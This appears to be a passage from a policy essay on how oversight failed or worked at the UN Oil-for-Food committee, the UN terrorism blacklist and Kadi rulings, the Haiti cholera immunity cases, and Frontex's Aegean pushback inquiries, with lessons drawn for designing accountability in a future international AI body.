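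To protect its allies, the American government tolerated the oil trade with Jordan and Turkey, which the sanctions had hurt badly, but it objected to the trade with Syria. Russia and France were reluctant to act against Syria. The effect was like that of a bargain, even without an agreement, because it was hard to insist on stopping some neighbours' smuggling while the committee ignored others'. In 2001 the United States and Britain tried to bring all of Iraq's border trade under control, but China, France and Russia opposed the plan, as did the neighbours that profited from the trade.

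American and British officials also worried that the sanctions would collapse. Other members were already criticising them for holding up dual-use goods, and British officials thought it politically impossible to hold up food or medicine over price alone. They preferred to use their limited influence to stop Iraq from acquiring weapons. Volcker and colleagues object that kickbacks could have paid for smuggled weapons more dangerous than the goods on hold.

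Smaller members had weaker motives and fewer resources. Dutch and Norwegian diplomats told the inquiry that they had not screened the contracts or had relied on the UN office to check prices. Several governments said they had no proof, only rumours. They were partly responsible for this, because the committee never asked the office for a fuller review of prices or agreed to tell suppliers that the fees were illegal. An American official said of the deadlock between members who wanted to preserve the sanctions and those who wanted to weaken them, "we cancelled each other out."

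Grant and Keohane, in warning about collusion, assumed that overseers would become too friendly. These overseers remained opponents, and they kept silent because they had different secrets to protect. National overseers would not necessarily have done better. American law restricted aid to countries that broke the sanctions, so successive presidents told Congress that they were waiving the restriction for Jordan and Turkey. Congress knew about part of the smuggling and let it continue.

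An international AI body could repeat this pattern if its members checked every project for the danger they feared most, such as help with designing weapons, but ignored misuse that harmed only people whom no member represented. Its founders could avoid one of the committee's mistakes, which was to require consensus for both approvals and investigations. A charter could require every member's approval for a risky project but let any one member start an investigation that the others could not stop. That would not help if, as with the kickbacks, no member was willing to accept the consequences of starting one.

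### The officials and the auditors

The committee also depended on Benon Sevan, who ran the Office of the Iraq Programme. The inquiry concluded that he secretly asked Iraq for oil allocations and profited from them. His office received company names, contract numbers and bank account details showing that Iraq was demanding kickbacks. The committee repeatedly asked for information, but the office did not pass on everything it had, and none of its regular reports to the Security Council mentioned the kickbacks.

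The UN had auditors who might have discovered this. Its Office of Internal Oversight Services investigated fraud and waste. But for programmes outside the regular UN budget, such as this one, the managers under investigation controlled the investigators' funding, and Sevan refused requests for more staff. The nine UN agencies that worked in northern Iraq carried out only sixty-six internal audits between them, and one agency carried out none. The UN's external auditors spent about $1 million on the programme, mostly checked its accounts and found no fraud.

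Volcker and colleagues observe that governments usually watch UN agencies more closely when they donate the money themselves. Iraqi oil paid for the whole programme, so no member government was losing its own taxpayers' money. The programme therefore lacked fiscal accountability, one of the stronger mechanisms on Grant and Keohane's list. A joint AI body funded by income from its own systems could have the same weakness.

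In *Horizontal Accountability in Intergovernmental Organizations* (2008), the political scientist Alexandru Grigorescu asked why the UN's auditors and similar offices elsewhere were so weak. He used "horizontal accountability" in a sense close to O'Donnell's, to mean oversight by internal offices rather than by member governments. He interviewed twenty-one national and international officials who had helped to set up or run such offices.

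Grigorescu traces the offices' weakness to two causes. Governments began with an imperfect domestic model, the American inspectors general, and during the negotiations governments and the organisations' own officials deliberately made the new offices weaker still. As a result, the offices lacked independence from the senior managers they were supposed to investigate.

The interviewees asked to remain anonymous, so readers cannot easily check their accounts of who wanted what. But Sevan's budget refusals support the main point about independence, and they make Grigorescu's finding a serious difficulty for supporters of rival oversight. Member governments decide how independent the auditors are, and a government that hopes to gain from a body's misconduct has a reason to keep them weak. This weakens any hope that professional auditors would investigate what those governments overlook.

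### How the fraud came to light

Journalists had reported kickback demands as early as 1997 and widely reported the surcharge in late 2000. The committee could dismiss these stories as rumours. The 2003 invasion gave outsiders access to Iraqi government files. In January 2004 *Al-Mada*, a Baghdad newspaper, published a list of about 270 people, companies and organisations that had allegedly received oil allocations.

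The US Congress began investigating. MEMRI (2005), a group that monitors and translates Middle Eastern media, was invited to testify and recalls that Annan was under growing criticism when he appointed the Volcker inquiry in April 2004. By February 2005 the House International Relations Committee (2005) had held two hearings on the programme and on BNP's handling of its money. The Volcker inquiry could not compel governments to help. Russia and China withheld important information and refused to arrange access to some state-owned companies, and parts of the American government also declined to cooperate.

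When Volcker presented his September 2005 report to the Security Council, he criticised UN officials, member states and the Council itself, according to UN News' *No single nation can match UN; credibility must be restored, says Volcker* (2005). The inquiry's final report, in October, accused nearly half of the 4,500 participating companies of paying kickbacks or surcharges. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank that was highly critical of the programme, puts the number at more than 2,200, in 66 countries. After the final report, Annan urged governments to act against companies under their jurisdiction (UN News, *After final Oil-for-Food report, Annan calls for States to act*).

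In the United States, a jury convicted Tongsun Park, a lobbyist whom Iraq had paid to influence UN officials, and a judge sentenced him to five years in prison in 2007. Oscar Wyatt, a Texan oil trader, pleaded guilty the same year and was sentenced to about twelve months. Chevron, an American oil company, agreed to pay $30 million over surcharges on oil it had bought through middlemen. Prosecutors in New York also charged Sevan, but he denied wrongdoing and stayed in his home country, Cyprus, beyond their reach.

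Australia's case revealed the most about the committee. A public inquiry reported in 2006 that AWB, the country's monopoly wheat exporter, had paid about A$290 million to a Jordanian trucking company that was passing the money to Iraq. Canada, a competing wheat exporter, had raised suspicions with the UN in 2000. UN staff took the complaint to Australia's diplomats, whose government had the most to lose if it was true, and the diplomats accepted AWB's denial. Australian regulators later won civil penalties against former AWB managers, and the police dropped their criminal investigation.

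French courts took longer, acquitting the oil company Total in 2013 before convicting it on appeal in 2016 and fining it €750,000, more than thirteen years after the surcharges ended. These cases led to penalties for companies, traders and a lobbyist, but no government on the 661 Committee was penalised for what it had allowed.

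## The UN terrorism blacklist and the courts

Disagreement among the Security Council's members crippled the committee that supervised Iraq's trade. The same governments mostly agreed on terrorism, and a second committee of all fifteen members kept a blacklist of suspected terrorists and their financiers. Every UN member had to freeze the assets of anyone on it. The people on the list had no vote on the committee, and for years they had no right to learn why it had listed them.

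### How the committee chose names

In October 1999 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1267, which ordered states to freeze the funds of the Taliban, who controlled most of Afghanistan and were sheltering Osama bin Laden. In December 2000 it extended the freeze to bin Laden, al-Qaeda and their associates. It left what became known as the 1267 Committee to choose the names on the blacklist.

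A government proposed a name, and the committee added it unless a member objected within 48 hours. The proposing government decided how much evidence to share. Intelligence services had good reason to withhold most of it, so the other members might know very little about the person. The Council gradually tightened these rules. A resolution of December 2006 required governments to submit a "statement of case" with as much detail as possible, and another of June 2008 required the committee to publish a summary of its reasons for each listing.

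A listing had no end date. Banks froze a listed person's accounts, nobody could lawfully send him money, and from January 2002 other countries had to refuse him entry. In December 2002 the Council let national authorities release money for food, rent and medicine unless the committee objected.

The committee decided by consensus, so any member could have blocked a listing. But a member had little to gain by defending someone who could not vote in its elections. It risked offending the United States, which proposed many of the names in the weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and it would face blame if the person later financed a bombing. Members also had names of their own to propose, and a government that demanded proof against another's suspect could expect the same demand in return. In September 2002 the committee listed the Eastern Turkistan Islamic Movement, a Uighur militant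 group, at the request of China, the United States, Afghanistan and Kyrgyzstan.

Some governments did try to help their own citizens. In November 2001 the committee listed Al Barakaat, a network that many Somalis used to send money home, along with its Swedish branch and three Swedish citizens. Sweden had no seat on the Council, but it lobbied for the three men, and in August 2002 the committee removed two of them from the list. Two years later, staff of the US commission on the 11 September attacks reported that American investigators had failed to substantiate the claim that the network funded al-Qaeda.

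### Kadi's first case

Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, had to rely on the courts. The committee listed him on 17 October 2001, and two days later the European Union added his name to its own regulation, a law that applies directly in every member state. Kadi could not sue the Security Council, so in December he sued the EU's institutions over the regulation.

The lower EU court dismissed his case in 2005. The judges reasoned that obligations under the UN Charter override those under other treaties, and that the EU had copied a decision it had no power to alter, so reviewing the regulation would amount to reviewing the Security Council. They made an exception only for the few rules that no state may set aside, such as the ban on torture, and found no breach of them.

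Kadi appealed to the European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, and won on 3 September 2008. In the judgment, which NYU Law School reproduced for its *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2008*, the judges held that the EU's founding treaty gave them the power to review everything the EU's institutions did, and that no other international agreement could take that power away. They emphasised that they were reviewing the EU's regulation, not the UN's resolution. Since the UN Charter lets each state choose how to carry out a resolution under its own law, they could annul the regulation without disputing the resolution's authority in international law.

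The judges accepted that the EU could not warn Kadi before freezing his money, because he might have moved it. But they said it should have told him its reasons as soon as possible afterwards so that he could answer them. The EU had given neither him nor the court any evidence, so the judges could not tell whether the freeze had any basis. They ruled that the EU had violated his rights to be heard, to a legal remedy and to property.

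Several governments had argued that Kadi should use the UN's own procedure. Since March 2007, listed people had been able to send removal requests to a UN "focal point". The judges found that this was no substitute for a court. Only the government of the applicant's country of residence or citizenship could comment on the request, any committee member could veto it, and the committee did not have to explain a refusal.

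The ruling did not clear Kadi's name. The court said in its press release, *The Court Annuls the Council Regulation Freezing Mr Kadi and Al Barakaat's Funds* (2008), that the freeze might still prove justified, and it kept the regulation in force for up to three months so that the EU could fix its procedure.

### The evidence against Kadi

In October 2008 the committee released a summary of its reasons for listing Kadi. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gave him less than three weeks to reply and then froze his assets again. He sued again, and the lower court ruled for him in 2010.

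The Commission, the EU's Council of ministers and Britain appealed. Fourteen governments, including Britain, asked the European Court of Justice to overturn the ruling, and none supported Kadi. The Council of ministers argued that the courts were putting countries in both the EU and the UN in "an impossible position", because they could not obey both. The complaint was fair, but it also shows how little any of these governments cared whether the accusations were true.

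*Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2013) placed the burden of proof on the EU's institutions, not on Kadi. They did not have to produce every piece of evidence, and a single well-supported reason would have been enough to justify the freeze. They could not use secrecy as a reason to withhold evidence from the judges, though the judges could keep it from Kadi if security required this, perhaps giving him a summary. If the institutions produced nothing, the judges would decide on the material they had.

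The UN's summary contained five allegations. The judges found four specific enough for Kadi to answer, but no supporting evidence reached the court.

| Allegation | Kadi's answer | The court's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| He directed the Muwafaq Foundation, a charity that joined al-Qaeda in 2001 | It did relief work and had closed by 1998 | No evidence linked the charity to terrorism |
| In 1992 he hired an associate of bin Laden on the advice of an al-Qaeda financier | He knew of no such links and needed someone to run aid for refugees | This might have justified a freeze in 2002, but not its renewal in 2008 |
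| A militant leader said in 1995 that the charity had supported fighters in Bosnia | He did not know the man, and as far as he knew the charity had given no such support | Nothing allowed the judges to test the statement |
| People may have planned an attack on an American facility at a Bosnian bank in which he held shares | He had invested for commercial reasons, and auditors had found no sign of terrorist funding | No evidence supported the claim |
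| His Albanian companies passed money to extremists | Albania had decided not to pursue a criminal investigation of him | Too vague, because it named no companies, dates or recipients |

The Commission had never had the evidence, so it could not have produced it. It had relied on the committee, which had relied on the government that proposed Kadi's name. The judges overseeing the NSA had also depended on the agency's account of its own activities, but they could at least order its officials to explain.

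In March 2012, however, a federal judge in Washington upheld a separate American freeze on Kadi's assets, which the US Treasury lifted in 2014. The judge could read classified evidence and applied a standard that deferred heavily to the government. The European judgment therefore leaves open whether the United States had better evidence that it chose not to share.

*European Commission Et Al. V. Kadi (E.C.J.)* (2017), a commentary on the case, warns that Kadi's victory opened a "major gap" in the system of sanctions and may have contributed to its decline. A financier could exploit such a gap by moving money to a country that had stopped freezing it. But the system has survived, and its sanctions committee amended 21 entries on its list on 18 August 2026, according to the UN Security Council's *Security Council ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Amends 21 Entries* (2026).

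### What the Ombudsperson can do

In December 2009 the Security Council created an Ombudsperson, an independent official who reviews requests for removal from the UN list. The Ombudsperson collects information from governments, puts the allegations to the applicant and writes a report for the committee. Kadi applied, and the committee removed him in October 2012, before the 2013 judgment. FDD's *Europe's Top Court Rejects Sanctions Against Saudi Businessman* (2013) quotes a news report that confirms the year.

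The 2008 judgment probably helped to bring about this reform, but governments contributed too. Switzerland, Sweden, Denmark, the Netherlands and several others had been pressing the Council for fairer procedures. Some of them also opposed Kadi in court. This was consistent with seeking reform, because they wanted to obey the Council without their own judges stopping them, and a better UN procedure would have made that easier. Pressure from courts gave these governments a new reason to care about listed people.

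At first the Ombudsperson could only advise, and any committee member could block a removal. In June 2011 the Security Council changed the rules so that when the Ombudsperson recommends removing a person, the freeze ends after sixty days unless all fifteen committee members agree to keep it. A single member can still refer the case to the Council, where a permanent member might be able to veto the removal. No member made such a referral in the office's first decade.

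The committee had completed 100 cases through this process by the first of two 2024 reports from the Office of the Ombudsperson (2024). It granted 70 requests and denied 30, removing 65 people and 28 organisations from the list. Requests succeeded more often in earlier years, with 65 successes in the 88 cases completed by the end of 2021 (Office of the Ombudsperson, 2021) but only five in the next twelve. Twelve cases are too few to establish a trend, though the weakest listings may have been removed first.

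The Ombudsperson asks whether there is enough information to justify a listing today, so a person who has cut his ties with al-Qaeda can succeed even if the original listing was sound. These figures therefore do not mean that the committee had wrongly listed 70% of those who applied. People with good cases are also more likely to apply. Still, the committee had left many of these names on the list for years, and it removed them once someone outside the member governments examined the information.

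The Ombudsperson cannot force a government to hand over intelligence, cannot compensate anyone and does not deal with the UN's other sanctions lists. Applicants do not receive the full report. The post was vacant for almost a year from August 2017, and successive Ombudspersons complained that their UN contracts did not protect their independence. The European judges said in 2013 that the UN's procedure still did not guarantee effective judicial protection. The office had four cases pending at the time of its second 2024 report, and during the period covered the committee had removed one person from the list and kept another (Office of the Ombudsperson, 2024).

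The European judges cited the case of Youssef Nada, an elderly businessman who lived in Campione, a piece of Italy surrounded by Switzerland. The Swiss government enforced the UN travel ban by refusing to let him cross its territory, which confined him to about one and a half square kilometres for years. Swiss prosecutors dropped their investigation of him in 2005, but the committee did not remove him from the blacklist until 2009. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Switzerland had violated his rights. As in Kadi's case, the judges could act because a government had enforced the committee's decision under its own law.

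### Cholera in Haiti

Victims of a cholera epidemic in Haiti had no such government to sue, because the UN itself had caused the harm. In October 2010 peacekeepers arrived from Nepal, where cholera was common. Sewage from their base reached a tributary of the Artibonite, the main source of water for tens of thousands of people. *LaVenture et al v United Nations*, a filing in one of the lawsuits that followed, gives estimates of 10,000 dead and close to a million sick. In 2013 scientists the UN had earlier appointed to investigate concluded that the peacekeepers were the most likely source.

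Section 2 of a 1946 treaty, the Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations, gives the UN immunity from "every form of legal process" unless it expressly waives this immunity in a particular case. Section 29 requires the UN to provide another way of settling private disputes, such as claims for injury. The UN's agreement with Haiti also called for a claims commission, but the UN never set one up, in Haiti or in any other peacekeeping mission. When about 5,000 victims submitted claims in 2011, the UN took more than a year to reject them, saying they would involve a review of political and policy matters.

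The victims then sued in New York. *Access to Justice for Victims of Cholera in Haiti*, a law journal article sympathetic to them, describes the suit as "a last resort". The UN did not appear in court, but lawyers for the US government, its host, argued on its behalf. A judge dismissed the case in January 2015, and a federal appeals court, the Second Circuit, upheld the dismissal in *Georges v. United Nations* (2016).

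The victims mainly argued that the UN could claim immunity under Section 2 only if it had met its duty under Section 29. The appeals judges disagreed because Section 2 mentioned only one exception, an express waiver, which implied that there were no others. The governments that wrote the treaty could have made immunity conditional with words such as "provided that". The judges also gave great weight to the US government's reading of the treaty, which matched their own.

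The victims also argued that the UN had broken the treaty too seriously to keep relying on it. The judges did not decide this, because under American law private individuals generally cannot complain of a treaty breach unless a government that signed the treaty objects, and none had. Supporters of oversight by member states would expect some government to speak for the victims. Haiti's government might have done so, but it depended on the peacekeepers and on foreign aid.

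Philip Alston, an independent expert who reported to the UN on extreme poverty, called the UN's position "morally unconscionable, legally indefensible and politically self-defeating". *Case of the Day* (2016), on the legal blog Letters Blogatory, disagrees with him about the law but argues that the UN should now offer the victims some remedy. A second group of victims argued that the UN had waived its immunity by repeatedly accepting liability for damage caused by peacekeepers. The same appeals court rejected this argument in *LaVenture v. United Nations* in 2018, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2019.

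In December 2016 UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon apologised to Haitians and proposed a $400 million plan, half to fight cholera and half to help victims and their communities. Contributions were voluntary, and most governments gave little or nothing. By 2020 the UN had raised about 5% of the money. It had spent roughly $3 million on help for victims, mainly through community projects, and had not paid individual compensation.

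*Guarding the guards*, by the political scientist Gisela Hirschmann (2018), may help explain why Kadi fared better. She studied peace operations in Bosnia and Kosovo, where outsiders held international organisations to account for human rights violations after the usual methods had failed. She argues that this is more likely when the outsiders compete with one another, and when the organisation or those carrying out its decisions are vulnerable to human rights demands. The EU was vulnerable because its own courts could annul its laws. The UN ran the base in Haiti itself, and no court could order it to pay.

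### *Jam v. IFC*

Some international organisations have less legal protection than the UN. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), an arm of the World Bank that lends to private companies, lent $450 million for a coal-fired power plant in the Indian state of Gujarat. Local farmers and fishermen complained that the plant had polluted the air and damaged their land and water. The IFC's internal watchdog criticised its supervision of the project, but the complainants received no compensation as a result. They sued in Washington, where the IFC has its headquarters.

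In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the Supreme Court interpreted a 1945 American law that gives international organisations the "same immunity" as foreign governments. American courts rarely allowed anyone to sue a foreign government in 1945, but since 1976 a statute has allowed lawsuits over a foreign government's commercial activities in the United States. The Court ruled by seven votes to one that "same immunity" meant the immunity foreign governments have today, so organisations covered only by the 1945 law no longer had near-total immunity. Justice Stephen Breyer dissented, fearing that lawsuits would hinder organisations' work. Chief Justice John Roberts replied that governments could write stronger immunity into an organisation's charter, as they had for the UN.

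The farmers and fishermen still lost. Lower courts held that their complaint concerned conduct in India, not commercial activity in the United States, and in 2022 the Supreme Court refused to hear the case again. The ruling would matter more to an organisation that did its commercial work in the United States. It might matter to an AI body that sold access to its models from an American data centre, unless the body's treaty gave it greater protection.

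### Remedies against an AI body

Suppose an international AI body concludes from one member's intelligence that a company is secretly training a dangerous model, and tells every member to stop selling the company advanced chips. If each government carries out the decision under its own law, the company can challenge its government in court, much as Kadi challenged the EU. Each ruling would apply only within that court's jurisdiction, and a challenge would achieve little in a country whose judges do as the government tells them. But if the body's own inspectors wrongly shut down a data centre, or a model it runs injures people, the victims would be in a position closer to that of the Haitians, and their remedy would depend on what the treaty said about immunity.

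The governments writing the treaty could avoid repeating the wording that defeated the Haitian victims' claims by making the body's immunity conditional on a working claims tribunal. They could also require the tribunal to exist before the body starts operating, and fund compensation from members' compulsory contributions so that victims would not depend on voluntary donations. The EU provides a partial precedent, since its courts can hear cases against its own agencies, including its border agency, Frontex.

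Member governments would have reasons to resist review by national courts. A government might use its own courts to harass a body that had displeased it, and judges in different countries might issue contradictory orders. A single tribunal would avoid these problems, but the members would probably choose its judges. Erika de Wet, a professor of international law, warns in *Holding International Institutions Accountable* (2008) that member states sometimes weaken the complaints procedures inside international organisations. She sees review by national and regional courts as a complement to those procedures. An AI treaty could likewise create an internal tribunal and leave national courts free to review what their own governments do on the body's orders.

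Secret evidence would be harder to deal with. Governments might stop reporting suspicious AI projects if a foreign judge could demand their sources. The European court allowed for this by letting judges read evidence that Kadi could not see, but this doesn't help when the government holding the evidence won't share it. In Kadi's case, the court annulled the freeze. Doing the same with AI sanctions would protect an innocent company, but it could also release one that was training a dangerous model.

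## Frontex, its member governments and the European Parliament

Kadi could win his case because the European Union has courts that can overrule its other institutions. The EU also has a directly elected parliament and an anti-fraud office that can search EU agencies' premises. Frontex, the EU's border agency, answers to all three and to a board of national governments, so it has horizontal and vertical accountability.

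Frontex, which began work in 2005, helps countries guard the EU's outer borders by sending aircraft, patrol boats and officers, most of them on loan from other member countries. In the summer of 2022 it had more than 2,200 officers and staff in 17 operations, according to Frontex. From 2020 it faced allegations that it had covered up pushbacks by the Greek coast guard in the Aegean Sea. In a pushback, border guards force migrants back across a border without letting them apply for asylum. At sea this can mean towing a rubber boat towards the country it came from and leaving it there.

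### Who governs Frontex and who can question it

Frontex's *Management Board* page lists representatives of the border authorities of the EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland, and two representatives of the European Commission. The Commission and every EU country except Ireland have full votes. Most members are senior police or interior ministry officials. Greece's member comes from its police and his deputy from its coast guard. The board sets the budget, checks how the agency spends it, and appoints the executive director. According to Agence Europe's *Dutchman Hans Leijtens is new Executive Director of Frontex*, the Commission draws up a shortlist, the European Parliament questions the candidates, and the board chooses one for a five-year term.

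The Parliament also votes each year on whether to approve the agency's accounts, a decision known as discharge. It can summon the director, and it sets the agency's EU funding jointly with the governments. The European Anti-Fraud Office (OLAF) investigates serious misconduct by EU staff. Inside the agency, a fundamental rights officer watches for abuses and reports directly to the board.

Anyone who believes Frontex has harmed them can sue it for damages in the General Court, the lower EU court, and appeal on points of law to the Court of Justice. They can't sue it in the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, because the EU has not joined the convention that court enforces. Greece has joined, so a migrant can sue Greece there after going through the Greek courts.

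Frontex does not command its own operations. The country that hosts one gives the orders, including to crews from other countries.

### The press investigation and the board's own inquiry

On 23 October 2020, the investigative groups Bellingcat and Lighthouse Reports, the magazine *Der Spiegel* and the broadcasters ARD and TV Asahi reported that Frontex aircraft had been near several pushbacks in the Aegean. They claimed that Frontex knew about the pushbacks, did nothing to stop them and sometimes cooperated with those carrying them out.

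The board set up a working group within three weeks. Its members came from Germany, France, Greece, Hungary, Norway, Romania, Sweden, Switzerland and the Commission, so Greece, the government under suspicion, helped to run the inquiry. The group's final report, *Fundamental Rights and Legal Operational Aspects of Operations in the Aegean Sea* (Frontex, 2021), covered thirteen incidents. The group cleared eight, six of which took place entirely in Turkish waters. It could not establish what had happened in the other five, or in another that Bellingcat had reported.

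In one of the unresolved incidents, on the night of 18 April 2020, a Frontex aircraft filmed a Greek coast guard vessel towing an empty rubber boat towards Turkey with 20 to 30 people on the vessel's deck. At the maritime border the crew put the people back into the rubber boat and left. The pictures showed no engine on the rubber boat. The Greek coast guard replied that the boat had a working engine, which the angle might have hidden or the crew might have removed temporarily, and that nobody on board had asked for asylum. It also said that Turkish vessels were on the scene, but the pictures showed none there when the Greeks left. The working group had decided not to distinguish in general between physical evidence and personal statements, and concluded that it could not settle the matter.

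That August, a Greek official told the crew of a Frontex aircraft to fly on and not monitor a Greek patrol boat's encounter with migrants. The working group accepted this as normal procedure because the aircraft had other areas to watch. In October, a Swedish crew handed a rubber boat over to the Greeks inside Greek waters, then saw signs on radar that it might be being towed towards Turkey. The Swedes asked Frontex to open a serious incident report. They complained that a Frontex officer had obstructed them. Frontex denied this.

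Article 46 of Frontex's founding law requires the director to suspend or end an operation if he considers that there are serious or persistent violations of fundamental rights. The working group advised that this would not be justified. In the *Conclusions of the Management Board's meeting on 5 March 2021*, the board thanked the border guards for their professionalism, but criticised the agency for dropping the April case once Greece had replied. It told the agency to reform its reporting system and to hire forty fundamental rights monitors, who should have been in place three months earlier. By May the board believed that the facts in two of the unresolved cases supported an allegation of a possible violation, but the operation in Greece continued.

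### The Parliament's inquiry

In early 2021 the Parliament's civil liberties committee formed a scrutiny group with two members from each of the seven political groups. The scrutiny group held eight public meetings, questioned Frontex's director and obtained internal documents. It published its findings that July in the *Report on the fact-finding investigation on Frontex concerning alleged fundamental rights violations* (2021).

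The members did not find conclusive evidence that Frontex itself had carried out pushbacks, but they concluded that it had evidence supporting allegations against countries it worked with and had failed to follow this up "promptly, vigilantly and effectively". The agency usually closed a case when the host government denied the accusation. The director, Fabrice Leggeri, maintained that he knew of no information showing violations. Since 2017 he had left unanswered seven formal expressions of concern from the fundamental rights officer and at least forty of her comments on operations. By mid-2021 the agency had recruited only twenty of the forty monitors, while Leggeri was proposing to expand his own management office to 63 people.

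The inquiry also faulted the board, which had received many incident reports but apparently never discussed what they meant as a whole. In June 2021 the board only took note of ten new allegations against Greek border and coast guards. Its working group had not spoken to the journalists whose work had prompted the inquiry, to the Greek Ombudsman or to the UN's refugee agency, UNHCR.

Host governments could keep Frontex from seeing what they did by ordering its teams out of an area or refusing to give them information. Frontex also investigated only vessels that it had helped to pay for, so a government could use other vessels for operations more likely to violate people's rights. Officers on loan to the agency had less protection as whistleblowers than its own staff. After one filed a report, the host government reassigned that officer to another area.

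By then Frontex had suspended an operation over human rights only once, in Hungary. Its fundamental rights officer, part of its horizontal oversight, had first recommended the suspension five years earlier, but Frontex did not act until six weeks after the EU's highest court ruled against the Hungarian government. Even after the suspension, it continued to help Hungary deport people.

### The anti-fraud report and the director's resignation

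OLAF received a letter about Frontex on 8 October 2020, two weeks before the press investigation appeared. It opened a case in November and searched offices at the agency's headquarters in December. Statewatch's *European Anti-Fraud Office (OLAF)* page identifies them as the offices of Leggeri and his head of cabinet. OLAF's investigators interviewed twenty witnesses, collected written answers from ten more and analysed a large amount of data from the searches. They finished in February 2022.

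OLAF concluded that the allegations against three senior people were "proven". It found that the three had restricted the fundamental rights officer's access to information and kept her out of the handling of some incidents. They had moved a surveillance aircraft to another area, apparently in part to avoid witnessing incidents in the Aegean. They had heard three times that officers were afraid to report what they saw because of possible reprisals by the host country, but took no proper action. They had also given biased or incorrect accounts to the Commission and the Parliament.

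Some evidence suggests that the board was not united. The managers suspected several members, including the chair, of trying to protect the fundamental rights officer, so they advertised her post without involving the board. They also resented Commission officials for being, in their view, too concerned with fundamental rights, and one manager suggested questions that a friendly board member could use to embarrass the Commission's representative. The managers were trying something similar to the presidents O'Donnell described, who weakened their overseers by dividing them.

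The board met to discuss OLAF's findings on 28 and 29 April 2022, and Leggeri resigned. In his resignation letter, he complained that the agency's mandate had been quietly changed since his appointment. Two years later, French voters elected him to the European Parliament for the far-right National Rally.

The public still could not read the report. In *OLAF report on Frontex*, a set of questions to the Commission, members of the European Parliament had objected that they had no access to it either. According to an article on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law forum, even the acting director and the fundamental rights officer told the scrutiny group that they had not been allowed to read it. Journalists obtained a copy, and Euronews (2022) relayed *Der Spiegel*'s first account of it in July. In October the German freedom of information group FragDenStaat published the text in *Revealed*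 (2022).

### The vote on the accounts

In April 2021 the Parliament postponed its decision on Frontex's 2019 accounts because the inquiries were unfinished. It approved them that October but asked for part of the agency's 2022 budget to be held back until the agency improved. On 18 October 2022, days after the anti-fraud report became public, it refused to approve the 2020 accounts by 345 votes to 284, citing the misconduct under Leggeri.

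A refusal does not automatically cut the budget, recover money or dismiss anyone, and Leggeri had already left. But his successors had to explain their changes in public to people who would vote on future budgets. The 661 Committee never faced a budget vote, because Iraqi oil paid for the programme it supervised.

In December 2022 the board appointed Hans Leijtens, a Dutch border police commander, as the new director. The scrutiny group continued as a permanent body.

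### The migrants' lawsuits

To win damages from an EU agency, a claimant must show that the agency seriously breached a rule meant to protect individuals, that he suffered actual damage, and that the breach caused it. Two cases show how hard this is to prove when an agency and a state act together.

In October 2016 a Syrian Kurdish couple and their four children reached the Greek island of Milos and said they wanted asylum. A few days later Greece and Frontex flew them to Turkey. Fearing that Turkey would send them back to Syria, they fled to Iraq. In September 2023 the General Court dismissed their claim against Frontex. It found no causal link between the agency's conduct and the harm they claimed, reasoning that Frontex had no power to decide on asylum or to review Greece's deportation decisions. Rijpma (2023), a professor of EU law, criticised the ruling and called it short and matter-of-fact.

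On that reasoning, Frontex could help with any number of unlawful deportations without being liable. The Court of Justice largely overturned the ruling on 18 December 2025. It held that Frontex must check that a written deportation decision exists for every person on a joint flight, according to the press release *Joint return operations* (2025). It also held that Frontex can be liable alongside the host state for abuses during the flight.

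The other claimant, Alaa Hamoudi, is a Syrian who says he landed on Samos with 21 other people on 28 April 2020. He says Greek police took their phones and forced them back out to sea, where a Frontex aircraft passed overhead several times before the Turkish coast guard picked them up the next day. The General Court dismissed his claim in December 2023 because he could not prove conclusively that he had been there. The court did not rule on his request that Frontex hand over its documents.

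The Court of Justice overturned this decision on the same day as the other one. The judges reasoned that victims can rarely collect proof during a pushback and that Frontex is likely to have it, so requiring conclusive proof could give the agency "de facto immunity". According to the court's press release, *Action for damages brought against Frontex in a case of pushback* (2025), a claimant needs only prima facie evidence, meaning evidence detailed and consistent enough to call for an investigation. Hamoudi's own statement and a press article met this standard. The General Court must then obtain the relevant information from Frontex.

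The board's working group had examined an incident near Samos on the same dates. It found no sign in the agency's records that any Frontex crew had seen the incident, and it did not ask any victims for their accounts. That finding may be correct, but the General Court now has to test it against evidence from outside the agency.

Lawyers who had followed the cases welcomed the rulings. *The Luxembourg Showdown* describes them as ending Frontex's image as a "mere executor" of governments' decisions. Kunst (2026), in *Frontex before the EU Courts*, sees serious flaws in how the General Court handled proof, causation and the agency's duties. But the Court of Justice did not find Frontex liable. It sent both cases back to the General Court, more than nine years after the family's flight and more than five after Hamoudi's expulsion.

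It also remains difficult to decide who pays when an agency and a state cause the same harm. Favi's *The Shared Responsibility of Frontex and the Member States* examines which court should hear such a claim. Greek courts decide what Greece owes, and the EU's courts decide what Frontex owes. If both award full compensation, the victim receives it twice, but if each waits for the other, the victim may receive nothing for years. In a 1967 dispute over grain imports, the Court of Justice made importers pursue their claims in German courts before it would decide what the European institutions owed them.

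In a separate case, the European Court of Human Rights ruled in January 2025 that Greece had pushed a Turkish woman back across its land border in 2019, and found strong indications that such pushbacks were systematic. The court could not rule on Frontex's conduct.

### The case for the agency and the governments

Frontex and the board had serious arguments in their defence. At sea, officers must decide quickly, often at night, whether a boat is in distress and whether anyone on board wants asylum. The working group noted that smugglers and the Turkish coast guard affected what happened, and Frontex had recorded aggressive behaviour by Turkish crews. The law was also unclear in places. In January 2021 the board asked the Commission to explain when guards could turn a boat back, though the regulation on this was by then more than six years old. Operations coordinated by Frontex had also helped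 to rescue about 28,000 people in 2019.

Greece denied the allegations, and its own investigation found no evidence of pushbacks. The centre-right European People's Party, then the Parliament's largest group, argued in *No proof that Frontex violated human rights* that four months of scrutiny had found no proof that the agency was involved in any violation. The inquiry reached a similar conclusion about direct involvement, but it also criticised the agency's failure to act, which the party left out.

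The board's best argument against suspending the Aegean operation was that Frontex crews deter abuse and see what local guards do. This argument has some support, since the pictures of the April 2020 incident exist only because a Frontex aircraft was there. But it works only if the agency keeps watching, and OLAF found that managers had moved an aircraft partly to avoid seeing such incidents. After OLAF's report was published, Frontex issued a statement that treated the failures as practices of the past (Riehle, 2022, *Frontex Reacted to OLAF Report*).

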